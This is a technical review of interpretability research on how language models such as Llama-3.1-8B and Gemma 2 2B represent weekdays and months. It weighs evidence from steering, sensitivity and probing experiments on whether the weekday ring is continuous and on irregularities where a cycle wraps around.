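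None of these studies tests whether the two tasks share mechanisms. The closest evidence is that some of the heads Lan, Torr and Barez found for month sequences in Llama-2-7B also matter for addition, but most of these may only find the relevant numbers in the prompt. A researcher could test this directly by removing the 28 addition neurons from Llama-3.1-8B and asking it to continue "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", and separately removing its successor heads, if it has any, and asking for the day three days after Friday. If each removal damaged only one of the two tasks, the model would have separate mechanisms for them.

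## Is the weekday ring continuous or seven separate states?

A smooth closed curve can pass through any seven points, so drawing one through the weekdays doesn't show that a model uses the positions between them. Most of the interventions described so far moved an activation from one day's position to another's, skipping the positions in between. Engels and colleagues placed points at 100 angles around Mistral 7B's circle, but they recorded only which day had the highest logit at each point. With seven possible answers, such a map divides into seven wedges whether or not the model responds the same way to every point in a wedge.

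The ring is *continuous* if it meets two conditions. First, ordinary text must sometimes produce activations between two neighbouring days. Second, later layers must respond to those activations as intermediate values, such as something between Monday and Tuesday. If the ring fails both, it is better described as seven separate states in calendar order. Gupta and colleagues set much the same two requirements. They use the term *continuous manifold assumption* for the belief that every point on such a curve stands for a meaningful value.

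Either condition can hold without the other. A researcher might get an orderly effect by putting an activation between two days, even if no sentence ever produces one there. Or sentences might produce activations scattered between the days that have no effect on later layers.

No day falls between Monday and Tuesday, so points on the arc between them would have to represent something else. They could represent the time of day, since 11 p.m. on Monday is nearly Tuesday, or uncertainty about which day it is, as in "Monday or Tuesday".

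### Early and late in the day

Engels and colleagues asked whether the ring is continuous because the days in their plots sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. Their definition of a feature doesn't require continuity, but they thought it would make the circle seem more like a representation of time itself. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane in which the plain day names form a circle. The early version of each day lay towards the previous day, and the late version towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect.

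A continuous ring would produce this shift, but Engels and colleagues only plotted it. They did not check whether later layers use it, or whether words unrelated to time also move the days' representations.

The "weekend" tokens found between Saturday and Sunday are also possible evidence of a continuous ring. But "weekend" covers both days, so a point between them could be a blend of the two rather than a position on a scale that runs all the way round the week.

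### Steering along a curve in a late layer

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for treating the ring as a curve. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, then averaged the activations for each correct answer to get seven centroids. Through these they fitted a periodic cubic spline, which is a closed curve made of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly all the way around.

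They then did the same for the model's outputs. For each question they recorded the probability of each of the seven days, plus an eighth figure for everything else, and took the square root of all eight. The distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ is then

$$d_H(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\bigl\|\sqrt p-\sqrt q\bigr\|,$$

known as the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Wurgaft and colleagues call this space of outputs *behaviour space*.

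The days also form a ring in behaviour space, because of the probability the model gives to wrong answers. Suppose it always gives the right day a probability of 0.8 and each neighbouring day 0.1. The output for Monday is then 0.66 away from the output for Tuesday, 0.95 from Wednesday's and 1 from Thursday's. If the remaining 0.2 went to words other than days, all seven outputs would be equally far apart and there would be no ring.

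With a curve in each space, the researchers compared two ways of steering from one day to another, say from Tuesday to Friday. Linear steering takes the straight line between the two centroids,

$$\pi_{\text{lin}}(t)=(1-t)\,h_0+t\,h_1,$$

while manifold steering moves steadily along the curve,

$$\pi_{\text{m}}(t)=s\bigl((1-t)\,u_0+t\,u_1\bigr),$$

where $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the positions of the two days on the curve and $s$ turns a position into an activation. Each path had 50 stops, and the researchers averaged the outputs over 16 prompts.

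Steering along the curve moved probability from Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday to Friday, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a shorter account by the same team, adds that the straight path sometimes made words that aren't days the most likely output. The researchers also measured how far each path strayed from the curve in behaviour space. The total averaged 0.34 for manifold steering and 0.93 for linear steering, and the ratios were similar for months, letters and ages.

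They also worked backwards from a path along the curve of outputs, searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the original curve moderately well, with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

### What the smooth outputs leave open

These results are good evidence that steering through the days in order works better than cutting across the middle of the ring, but much weaker evidence that the model represents anything between two days.

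One difficulty is that both curves are observed only at the seven days. Wurgaft and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the two weekday curves, but the points they compared were 84 interpolated ones, four for each of the 21 pairs of days, and only seven centroids. The "natural" outputs against which they judged a path halfway between Monday and Tuesday are also interpolated.

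The comparison with linear steering is also uneven. Manifold steering replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while linear steering replaced the whole activation. Some of the damage along the straight path may come from losing the part of the activation outside those components.

The late layer matters most because only a few layers remain after layer 28, so a gradual change in the activation leads fairly directly to a gradual change in the logits. Suppose that Monday's logit starts 3 above Tuesday's and falls steadily to 3 below it. Considering only those two days, the probability of Monday goes from 0.95 to 0.82, 0.50, 0.18 and 0.05 at successive quarters of the path. Two competing answers are enough to produce this smooth change, without any representation of a time between the two days.

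### Steering early

Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the steering near the beginning of the model, where later layers still have to work with the result. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." and steered at the weekday token in layer 2. For a prompt about day $s$ with activation $a$, the steered activation is

$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s,$$

where $c_s$ is the centroid of the prompt's own day and $\sigma(u)$ is a point on the spline. The formula takes out the average Monday, puts in a point from somewhere on the ring, and leaves everything specific to the sentence alone. If $u$ is the position of Thursday, this is ordinary steering by a difference of averages. If $u$ lies between Thursday and Friday, it tests an arc.

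They chose these sentences over the date questions because a date question almost forces the model to name a day, which could make any representation look discrete. The model gave the seven days 74 percent of the probability at the answer to a date question, but 2 percent at the full stop that ends "she missed her train."

Steering equal distances around the ring in layer 2 had very unequal effects. The output probabilities and the residual stream in layer 28 hardly changed near each day, but changed quickly midway between neighboring days. Plotted against the distance steered, the response looks like a staircase with seven steps. The contrast between slow and fast changes grew from layer to layer, so it doesn't come from the final conversion to words. When Gupta and colleagues steered in layer 28 instead, the response was smoother, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found.

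Steering at the starting day in layer 2 also produced the staircase on Wurgaft and colleagues' own date questions, while steering at the last token in layer 28 produced a smooth curve on the same questions. The two groups' measurements therefore agree, but the groups disagree about which site shows how the model represents days. The sites also differ in more than layer, because the first holds the starting day and the second holds the answer.

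### Sensitivity as a sign of ordinary activations

A staircase pattern shows that later layers pull points near Monday towards Monday. Gupta and colleagues also argue that the points between days aren't ordinary activations, but for this they rely on an earlier finding about how models respond to small changes.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations $A$ and $B$ of two prompts after the first layer, moved gradually from one to the other using $A+\alpha(B-A)$, and measured how much the output changed. The prompts differed only in their last word. For the endings "the street was very" and "the street was in", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. The researchers concluded that activations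 lie in *stable regions* with sharp borders, which were absent in untrained models and sharpened during training. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that real activations are surrounded by a region where small changes barely affect the output, while artificial activations assembled from SAE latents are not. Low sensitivity may therefore be a mark of activations that occur in ordinary use.

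To measure it, Gupta and colleagues used the Jacobian, a table of how much each coordinate of the layer-28 activation changes for a tiny change in each coordinate of the layer-2 activation:

$$J=\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{res}_{28}}{\partial x},\qquad \|J\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}^2}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ summarises the sensitivity in all directions at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, $J$ has nearly 17 million entries, so the researchers estimated the norm. They used 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from its centre, covering points inside, on and outside the curve.

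The map has seven low areas, each centred on a day and stretched outwards from the centre, like the spokes of a wheel. The paper's title comes from this picture. These figures show how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them:

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
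| At random, outside the days' subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The figures along the ring describe the height of the steps. If the sensitivity rises and falls as a simple wave, a ratio of 3.71 means about 68 percent of the response happens in the middle half of each arc. The share would be 74 percent for Mistral 7B and 55 percent for GPT-2 XL, compared with 50 percent for an even response. The two newer models have clear steps with sloping sides, while GPT-2 XL has hardly any step.

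The argument about ordinary activations depends more on the other rows. An activation that never occurs in normal use should be fragile whichever way one pushes it, but in Llama the overall difference is only 12 percent. The difference is 9 percent for random directions outside the days' subspace, which helps the argument because a push in such a direction doesn't move the activation towards another day. Differences of this size are modest support for the claim that activations on the arcs don't normally occur, and the GPT-2 XL results don't support it.

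### Do the seven day names cause the seven steps?

English has seven names for the days, so the staircase might come from the output vocabulary and be weak evidence about the model's internal representation. Steering does change the logits of the day names a lot, even in sentences where the model is very unlikely to name a day next.

Gupta and colleagues removed the day names from the calculation by setting their logits to minus infinity before computing probabilities. The response became much smaller but kept its seven peaks. The logit of "Tuesday" changes most near Tuesday, so its response has a single peak around the ring, while the responses of many words unrelated to the calendar have seven. The unembedding vectors of these words are no more similar to those of the day names than the vectors of random words are, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from the day names.

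The day names therefore amplify the pattern but are not its only source. The mask covered 14 tokens (each day's name with and without a leading space) but not abbreviations such as "Tues".

### Clock time

The occupancy tests check more directly whether any activations fall between the days. For time of day, Gupta and colleagues used the prompt "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 clock times and all seven days, and read the activation at the weekday token. The main direction for clock time is at 88 degrees to the plane of the weekday ring, so the model represents the hour and the day almost entirely separately.

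A small part of the effect falls within the plane, and it has the sign that Engels and colleagues reported. Early hours shift a day towards the day before, and late hours shift it towards the day after. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days are between 44.3 and 59.8 degrees apart, compared with 51.4 degrees if they were evenly spaced. If the ring represented time continuously through the week, a day's first and last hours would lie about 26 degrees on either side of noon, so the observed shift is at most a quarter of what a continuous ring would produce. Phrases that don't mention time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", moved the days by similar amounts.

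A small shift could still matter if later layers use it. To test this, the researchers used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They added up the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time to get the model's predicted hour. They then moved the activation at "Wednesday" up to halfway towards Tuesday or Thursday. If the ring is continuous, the point halfway to Thursday should represent the very end of Wednesday.

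Pushing along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size in a random direction changed it by less than 0.03 hours. But pushing along the part of the difference between "late" and "early" that points off the ring moved the prediction 1.1 hours later in one direction and 1.8 hours earlier in the other. A push of this size at the weekday token can therefore change the hour, so the failure along the ring isn't due to a weak intervention or an insensitive measurement.

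This is the most convincing of the tests. It rules out the idea that the ring stores the hour in Llama-3.1-8B, though Engels and colleagues made their observation in Mistral 7B. The shift could still record that late Wednesday is close to Thursday, which might affect a prediction about what happens "tomorrow" without affecting the hour.

### Uncertainty between two days

If a model is uncertain whether a flight leaves on Monday or Wednesday, it might represent this in several ways. It could use the point on the ring midway between the two days, at full distance from the centre. It could average the two days' representations, which gives a point at the same angle but closer to the centre. Or it could keep one day's angle and move towards the centre, like a weaker "Monday". On a regular heptagon, the average of two neighbouring days lies at 90 percent of the radius, that of days two apart at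 62 percent, and that of days three apart at 22 percent.

The main set of prompts runs from "Always on Monday, never on Wednesday" through "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday" to the reverse of the first. It covers every pair of days in both orders, with 32 ways of ending the sentence, for a total of 6,720 prompts. Gupta and colleagues read the layer 28 activation at the final full stop.

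The activations stayed near one of the two spokes. When the prompt made the two days equally likely, the activations were 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when it left no doubt about the day, but their angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed (0.22 of a day instead of 0.19). When the prompt made the other day more likely, 76 to 95 percent of the activations lay along that day's spoke. Five other sets of prompts, with wordings such as "nine in ten" and "perhaps", gave the same pattern.

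It was important to look at individual activations because averages can be misleading. If half of the activations lie near Monday and half near Wednesday, their average lies in the direction of Tuesday, so a plot of averages would show smooth movement around the ring that no single activation makes. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by analysing the two groups separately.

However, the test gives clear results only for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, which matter most here, the two spokes are too close together for the groups to separate cleanly. The point midway around the ring from Monday to Wednesday is Tuesday, and the point midway from Monday to Thursday is where a continuous ring would put "Tuesday or Wednesday". Because both points would already have other meanings, a model could avoid them and still use the arc between Monday and Tuesday for "Monday or Tuesday".

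Wurgaft and colleagues' result in the larger Llama 3.1 70B supports the same conclusion as the spokes. They grouped the date questions by the size of the count, since larger counts leave the model less certain. Each group formed its own ring, and the rings lay side by side like slices of a curved cylinder. Uncertainty in that model varies along a separate direction and doesn't fill the gaps between days.

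### Weekdays in web text

The arcs might represent something other than time or uncertainty, so Gupta and colleagues searched more widely, using 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring in layer 28 and the remaining 32,799 for the test.

Activations for the same day were spread over a typical distance of 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart, so the activations for different days overlap and fill the space between them. This overlap is consistent with a continuous ring, but it could also come from the surrounding text. For example, a sentence about office hours could shift the activation for whatever day comes at its end, even if the model represents no position between Monday and Tuesday.

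To separate the effect of the day from that of the context, the researchers replaced the last word of every excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions, leaving only the part of the activation that depends on the day. The typical spread fell from 0.65 to 0.23 radii, and the clouds became seven separate clusters. If each cloud were round and normally distributed, about one activation in six would have been closer to a given neighbouring day's centre than to its own before the subtraction, and about one in 350 afterwards. Context mostly shifts the whole ring, stretches it somewhat and hardly rotates it.

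English word order limits what this test could find. In this kind of transformer, the activation at "Monday" can't depend on later words, so it can't reflect the "night" in "Monday night" or the "Tuesday" in "Monday or Tuesday". Anything the model represents about Monday night must be at "night" or later. Gupta and colleagues looked at later tokens, where the ring shrinks to roughly a tenth of its size and the day is mostly unreadable from it, but they didn't search there for intermediate values. Because the test's excerpts end in a weekday, they also leave out "weekend", the one word already known to lie between two days in Mistral 7B.

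### How far the evidence goes

Together, the three tests favor seven separate states over a continuous ring as a description of how Llama-3.1-8B represents a weekday at the word itself. The sensitivity measurements are weaker evidence than the map makes them look. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what causes flat regions, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the activations that ordinarily occur in a model. Janiak and colleagues found stable regions in several model families but not in Gemma, so the test may not work on every model.

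The measurement also lacks a positive control, which would be an even response for a concept that everyone accepts as continuous. In larger Qwen2 models, Janiak and colleagues found less difference between similar and dissimilar prompts, and they suggest that more capable models make precise distinctions even between near-synonyms. If any two words produce a step in a capable model, a step between Monday and Tuesday is weak evidence about weekdays in particular.

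The spline could also be the cause. Its path between the days is a guess, and another route from Monday to Tuesday might pass through less sensitive points. Gupta and colleagues reply that this would itself be a reason to distrust fitted curves. That is a fair warning about the method, but the model might still have a continuous ring that the spline misses.

The sensitivity results cover three models, but the main occupancy results cover only one. Weekdays are also an unfavourable case for continuity, because there are only seven names, each a single token in these models, and no day falls between two consecutive days. Even clear evidence that models represent weekdays as seven separate states wouldn't show that they represent colour, temperature or age the same way.

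### Tests that could settle it

Gupta and colleagues' two requirements for a continuous ring would be met if someone found a kind of sentence that puts activations well inside an arc, and then showed that moving them along the arc changes a prediction accordingly. "Late on Monday" met neither requirement in Llama-3.1-8B. Repeating the hour experiment in Mistral 7B would test the original observation in the model Engels and colleagues used.

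Wurgaft and colleagues' claim is mostly about control, and it could hold even if the model has only seven weekday states. A simpler path that worked as well would count against the curve. They compared the curve with a direct line, which misses Wednesday and Thursday on the way from Tuesday to Friday. A path made of straight segments from each day to the next would visit the same days in the same order without following the arcs. If its outputs were just as natural, the benefit would come from visiting the days in order and not from the curve between them.

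Ages would allow a fairer test of the curve than weekdays, because the intermediate values exist. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their spline through every age from 10 to 100. One could instead fit it through every tenth age and check whether 34 and 37 fall in the right places on it. One could also check whether steering to those points from an early layer makes the model answer "34" and "37".

Dates would test continuity better than weekdays. In "the 28th of January", the number comes before the month, so the activation at "January" could lie towards February, and a model can be asked which day of the month comes next in a sentence. If late dates moved "January" most of the way to the edge of its arc, and steering along the arc moved the predicted date, the ring of months would meet both conditions for being continuous. If neither happened, that would be evidence for separate states that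 weekdays can't provide.

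## Irregularities at the boundary and what they show

Even if the weekday ring consists of seven separate states, the step from Sunday to Monday may differ from the other six. "Discontinuity" can refer to wrong answers when a count runs past December into January, to neighbouring items that lie unusually far apart or close together, or to a feature that works for most months but fails for January. These problems need not occur together. For example, a model with an even ring of months can still get "two months after December" wrong if it doesn't count with the ring, and a model with a wide gap between Sunday and Monday can still name Monday after Sunday every time.

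### Wrong answers when a count crosses the boundary

When counting forward by up to one cycle, Llama-3.1-8B makes nearly all its mistakes on questions whose answer lies past the end of the cycle. Feucht and colleagues sorted their questions by the sum of the starting item and the count. "Three months after June" has a sum of 9, which stays within the year, while "three months after November" has a sum of 14, which doesn't. Their percentages work out to these numbers of mistakes:

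| Task | Mistakes | Mistakes past the end | Accuracy within the cycle | Accuracy past the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 26 of 144 | 26 | 100% of 66 | 67% of 78 |
| Weekdays | 4 of 49 | 3 | 95% of 21 | 89% of 28 |
| Hours | 17 of 576 | 17 | 100% of 300 | 94% of 276 |

The model answered every question within the year correctly, including "eleven months after January", so the larger counts in questions past the end of the year (8.3 months on average, compared with 4.3) don't explain the mistakes. It also got 97 percent of plain additions right with numbers up to 100, so the size of the sums doesn't explain them either.

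Feucht and colleagues also asked about counts of up to two cycles, so that some answers required subtracting the length of the cycle twice. Accuracy fell sharply with each subtraction:

| Cycles to subtract | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| One | 68.1% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| Two | 30.8% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

Wrong answers to questions with large sums were typically off by a constant number of places. This would happen if the model subtracted the wrong amount, but no one has traced how it converts the sum to an item in the cycle.

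Feucht and colleagues conclude that these cycles still have a start and an end for the model, because it makes more mistakes on questions that cross the end of the year. If it answered by moving around a circle, "four months after November" would be no harder than "four months after January". Their conclusion is right about the computation, since the model adds in base 10 and then has to convert the sum. But the mistakes are very weak evidence about the shape of the ring, because a model that counts with numbers could make them even if the months were evenly spaced.

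In the hours task, 24 of the 300 questions counted as within the cycle have a sum of exactly 24, such as one hour after 23:00. The answer to these is 00:00, so they do cross midnight, and the model got all of them right. Crossing midnight is therefore not hard in itself. The model may have learned that 24:00 and 00:00 are the same time, which is easier than subtracting 24 from a larger sum such as 31.

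### Which number does Llama-3.1-8B give Monday?

The location of the boundary depends on how the model numbers the items. January is always month 1, but some calendars start the week on Monday and others on Sunday. Feucht and colleagues assumed that Monday was day 1 when they sorted the weekday questions, but their patching experiments suggest that the model doesn't number the days this way.

Patching weekday questions into addition prompts made the model print numbers consistently 4 higher than expected. For "three days after Friday", the expected sum is 5 + 3 = 8, but on this pattern the model would print 12. Monday therefore seems to count as 5 rather than 1. Patching in the other direction gave fairly consistent results under the same numbering. The unembedding vector for "Tuesday" is most similar to the one for "16", and the vector for "Wednesday" to the one for "17". If only the last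 digit matters, Tuesday is 6 and Wednesday is 7, which also makes Monday 5.

Steering the Fourier features worked best with a different numbering, in which Saturday is 0, Sunday is 1 and Monday is 2. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this numbering and don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11 and the following Monday is 12. For weekdays, the researchers steered only the features with periods 2, 5 and 10, which are the same for 0 as for 10. Steering towards 0 to 6 therefore also steers towards 10 to 16, which correspond to Saturday through Friday. This is only arithmetic, and no experiment has tested it. It also doesn't show where the model's week begins, since a list in which Monday is 5 would have to start on Thursday.

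We therefore can't use the weekday mistakes to locate a boundary between Sunday and Monday. If the model numbers the days differently, the first table puts some questions in the wrong column. Even if the table's numbering is right, 1 mistake in 21 questions and 3 in 28 are too few to show a difference. The evidence for months is much better, because the model made 26 mistakes on the 78 questions that go past the end of the year and none on the other 66.

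### Features that fail near the ends

Gould and colleagues trained a linear probe, using only numerals, to predict the last digit of an item's index. When they tested it on other sequences, it failed on eight tokens: "January", "December", "Friday", "Saturday", "Sunday" and the Roman numerals "V", "X" and "XV". The only months it got wrong are the two on either side of the new year. Two months picked at random would be January and December only once in 66 times, so this is probably not a coincidence.

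Being next to the boundary isn't enough to explain the failures, though, because the probe got Friday wrong, which isn't next to the boundary of the week, and got Monday right, which is.

Gould and colleagues also trained probes for other moduli. The mod-12 probe, which matches the cycle of the year, got eight months right, including January and December, but failed on February, May, July and August. So the vectors for January and December do contain information about their index, and which months fail depends on what the probe has to predict. The mod-7 probe got every weekday wrong. Random guessing would do so about one time in three, so this result shows only that the probe found nothing useful for weekdays.

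With ten last digits for twelve months, November and December share features with January and February. Each shared feature behaves like only one of its two months:

| Feature | Months with this last digit | Month it behaves like |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | January, November | November |
| $f_2$ | February, December | February |

This collision leaves January and December without features of their own. The later month gets the feature in one pair and the earlier month gets it in the other, so a preference for later months can't explain the pattern.

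However, the collision doesn't explain why the probe fails on January and December. The probe outputs only the last digit, which is 1 for both January and November, so it doesn't have to distinguish them. The collision also can't explain the failures on weekdays, because the seven days have seven different last digits.

The mod-10 features can't steer weekdays. When Gould and colleagues passed the features through the successor head, they found no clear diagonal pattern linking each feature to the next day. The features also failed on letters, which don't wrap around after Z, so the failure on weekdays is poor evidence that the cycle itself causes the problem.

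### What happens to an index past the end

In a separate test, Gould and colleagues combined the index part of "VII" with the sequence part of "Monday" and got "Sunday". Combining "XII" with "January" in the same way gave "December". The projections can therefore recover an index for the last day and the last month, even though the last-digit probe fails on both.

The ambiguous Roman numerals accidentally tested what happens when the index is larger than the cycle. "V" is also the 22nd letter of the alphabet, and its index part behaved like 22. These are the results of combining it with other sequences:

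| Sequence part from | Result | Item 22 if the sequence wrapped around |
|---|---|---|
| "first" | "second" | (no cycle) |
| "Monday" | "Tuesday" | Monday |
| "January" | "February" | October |

Each result is the second item of its sequence, which matches the last digit of 22 but not where a count of 22 would land in a cycle of 7 or 12. The letter "I" behaved like 9, and combining it with "Monday" gave "Sunday". The ninth day of a repeating week would be Tuesday, so the result seems to have stopped at the end of the list. Combining "X", the 24th letter, with "January" gave "December", which fits both a twelve-month cycle and a list that stops at its last item.

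These are only a few odd cases, and the projections' training included no weekday or month with an index this large. Still, the cases suggest that the shared index in Pythia-1.4B doesn't wrap around with the calendar. If this model can step from Sunday to Monday, the head probably needs information specific to weekdays to do so.

### The greater-than bias

A successor head attending to "third" promotes "fourth" most, but it also gives "seventh" a higher logit than "first". Gould and colleagues call this tendency to favour later items over earlier ones the greater-than bias. They found it by examining the head's weights, without running the model on any sentences.

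When the researchers passed only the mod-10 features through the head, it promoted tokens with the next last digit without clearly favouring larger numbers. The bias towards larger numbers must therefore come from other information in the token's vector, perhaps a rough measure of how far along the sequence the item is.

This explains why steering to earlier items usually fails. Suppose, with made-up logits, that the vector for "35" gives 2 to every larger number and −2 to every smaller one. Exchanging $f_5$ for $f_3$ should turn 35 into 33, so the head should output 34. If the exchange adds 3 to every number that ends in 4, then 34 gets a logit of 1 and 44 gets 5. So 44 outscores 34, and it has the right last digit but is ten too high. Gould and colleagues saw this error in two thirds of their attempts to give the numbers from 20 to 29 an earlier last digit. Their attempts to move "March"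 back to January or February failed too.

Gould and colleagues compare their finding with the greater-than circuit that Hanna and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small in 2023. That circuit mainly handles numbers, and promoting every later number suits its task. The same tendency helps a successor head less, because each item has only one successor. It can still help in ordinary text, where a passage that mentions "first" may go on to "third". In one test on Pythia-1.4B, such cases accounted for about 10 percent of the head's benefit, compared with 33 percent for succession.

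"Later" has no fixed meaning in a cycle. Monday comes after Sunday, but it is also the first item of a list that ends with Sunday. Whether the bias causes trouble at this step depends on its form. Suppose the head adds 4 to the successor's logit and subtracts 2 from the logit of every earlier item. After "Sunday", all six other days count as earlier, so Monday is still highest at 2, with Sunday at 0 and the other five days at −2. But if the head instead subtracts 1 for each place back in the list, Monday gets 4 − 6 = −2, below Saturday at −1 and Sunday at 0.

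Head 9.1 in GPT-2 small ranked Monday first after Sunday, so the bias doesn't always prevent the step. A graded bias would produce the excess logit for Sunday in the reduced circuit, but so would head 10.3 copying from the prompt.

### Uneven gaps between the days

The measured gaps between neighbouring days are uneven, although the heptagon of days in the plots by Engels and colleagues suggests even spacing. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found gaps of 44 to 60 degrees, whereas even spacing would make each gap about 51 degrees.

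Gemma 2 2B has much more uneven spacing. A small, informal replication of the experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a closed curve through the average activation for each answer day, in layer 20 of 26. It also fitted curves to the model's output probabilities and to the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a trained dictionary similar to an SAE. These are the shares of each curve between one day and the next, assuming that the published value for a day is the gap that follows it:

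| Gap | Activations | Transcoder features | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Tuesday | 0.113 | 0.144 | 0.097 |
| Tuesday to Wednesday | 0.159 | 0.280 | 0.123 |
| Wednesday to Thursday | 0.176 | 0.185 | 0.136 |
| Thursday to Friday | 0.254 | 0.112 | 0.182 |
| Friday to Saturday | 0.046 | 0.104 | 0.143 |
| Saturday to Sunday | 0.101 | 0.088 | 0.137 |
| Sunday to Monday | 0.151 | 0.117 | 0.182 |

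In the activations, Friday, Saturday and Sunday are close together, and the widest gap separates them from Thursday. The gap from Sunday to Monday is the fourth largest of the seven and close to what even spacing would give. If each published value is instead the gap before a day, the Sunday-to-Monday gap is 0.113, which is narrower than average.

The widest gap comes before Friday in the activations and before Wednesday in the transcoder features. In the output probabilities, the gap before Friday ties for widest with the gap from Sunday to Monday. All three columns describe the same model on the same prompts, so a statement such as "the weekend is bunched together" needs to include where the spacing was measured. Each column comes from a single fit, without error estimates.

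### How mean-centring changed the result

The Gemma replication also compared the days by cosine similarity, but the first results were misleading. Every pair of days had a cosine close to 1 in the activations, while the transcoder features showed clear differences. This made it look as if the transcoder had separated days that the model barely distinguished.

Most of this contrast came from a large vector that all seven activations shared. If the days form a regular heptagon of radius 1 and every activation also contains the same vector of length 10, at right angles to the heptagon's plane, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.996 and the farthest days 0.981. Subtracting the average of the seven activations removes the shared vector and changes these cosines to 0.62 and −0.90.

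After this correction, the activations showed weak similarity between neighbours and negative similarity between distant days. The advantage of the transcoder features became much smaller. The grouping of Friday, Saturday and Sunday became easier to see in the activations and the output probabilities. In the transcoder features, Friday and Sunday had negative similarity, like other non-neighbouring days.

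Centring doesn't affect the gaps in the table. Subtracting the same vector $m$ from two points leaves the distance between them unchanged:

$$\|(a-m)-(b-m)\| = \|a-b\|.$$

The shared vector was therefore responsible for the misleading cosines, but it can't be responsible for the uneven spacing.

### Does the closed curve show that the ring closes?

Researchers have to choose whether a curve is closed or open before they fit it. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, point out that Wurgaft and colleagues chose closed curves for weekdays and months and open ones for letters and ages. A smooth arc from Sunday to Monday in a plot of the weekday curve was therefore assumed before the fit. The arc's length is still informative, because a closed curve has to cross any gap between the two days.

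Gupta and colleagues checked that the shortest closed route through the seven average activations visits the days in calendar order. This rules out a scrambled ring, but the open chain worked out earlier would also pass, because its shortest closed route also goes through the days in order and then jumps from the last back to the first.

Oozeer and colleagues developed a steering method that doesn't require anyone to choose between a closed and an open curve. They trained an encoder so that distances between encoded activations matched distances between the model's outputs. The method's steering paths stayed closer to natural outputs than the better baseline's did for weekdays and months, but not for letters and ages. The number of items, rather than their cyclic order, could explain this difference, because weekdays and months are also the two smallest sets, with 7 and 12 items compared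 with 22 letters and 91 ages. Oozeer and colleagues also judged the paths with the same kind of fitted curve that Wurgaft and colleagues had used, so the evaluation still assumed that weekdays form a closed curve.

### Five explanations and their predictions

An irregular ring could have several causes, and more than one may operate at once. They make different predictions about where the irregularities should occur:

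| Explanation | Prediction for the spacing | Prediction for mistakes and failed features |
|---|---|---|
| A numbered list with an end | One wide gap, between the last item and the first | Mistakes when a count passes the last item |
| Asymmetry in text | Items that occur together more often are closer, wherever they are in the cycle | No special difficulty at the boundary |
| Weekend and season meanings | Saturday is close to Sunday, and December to January | Confusion within a weekend or season |
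| Ambiguous tokens | "May", "March" or "Sun" is out of place | Failures that shrink when the context makes the meaning clear |
| Artefacts of measurement | The gaps move when the method or the prompts change | The failures move when the probe changes |

Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes with months clearly support the idea that it counts along a numbered list with an end. The spacing of the days in Gemma 2 2B's ring doesn't support the same idea, because the widest gap in the activations comes after Thursday, where no calendar ends the week. If the week ended on Saturday instead of Sunday, the gap from Saturday to Sunday should be wide, but it is narrower than average.

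A wide gap between Sunday and Monday would be hard to interpret, because that step marks both the end of the weekend and the end of a list that finishes on Sunday. The gap between Friday and Saturday can help distinguish the two explanations. It should also be wide if the weekend is responsible, whereas the end of the list gives no reason to expect a wide gap there.

In Gemma 2 2B, the activations for Friday and Saturday are closer together than those for any other pair of adjacent days. This fits a group of leisure days from Friday to Sunday better than a two-day weekend. Such a group would also explain the wide gap between Thursday and Friday, but it would predict another wide gap between Sunday and Monday, and that gap is ordinary. The idea of a weekend therefore explains at most part of the pattern.

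Asymmetry in text and the meaning of the weekend overlap as explanations, because a model learns what a weekend is from text. "Saturday" and "Sunday" could be similar because they often occur together, or because both occur with words like "match" and "church". Deleting the entries for pairs of days from the matrix of word co-occurrence counts, as Karkada and colleagues did for pairs of months, would show how much of this similarity comes from other words.

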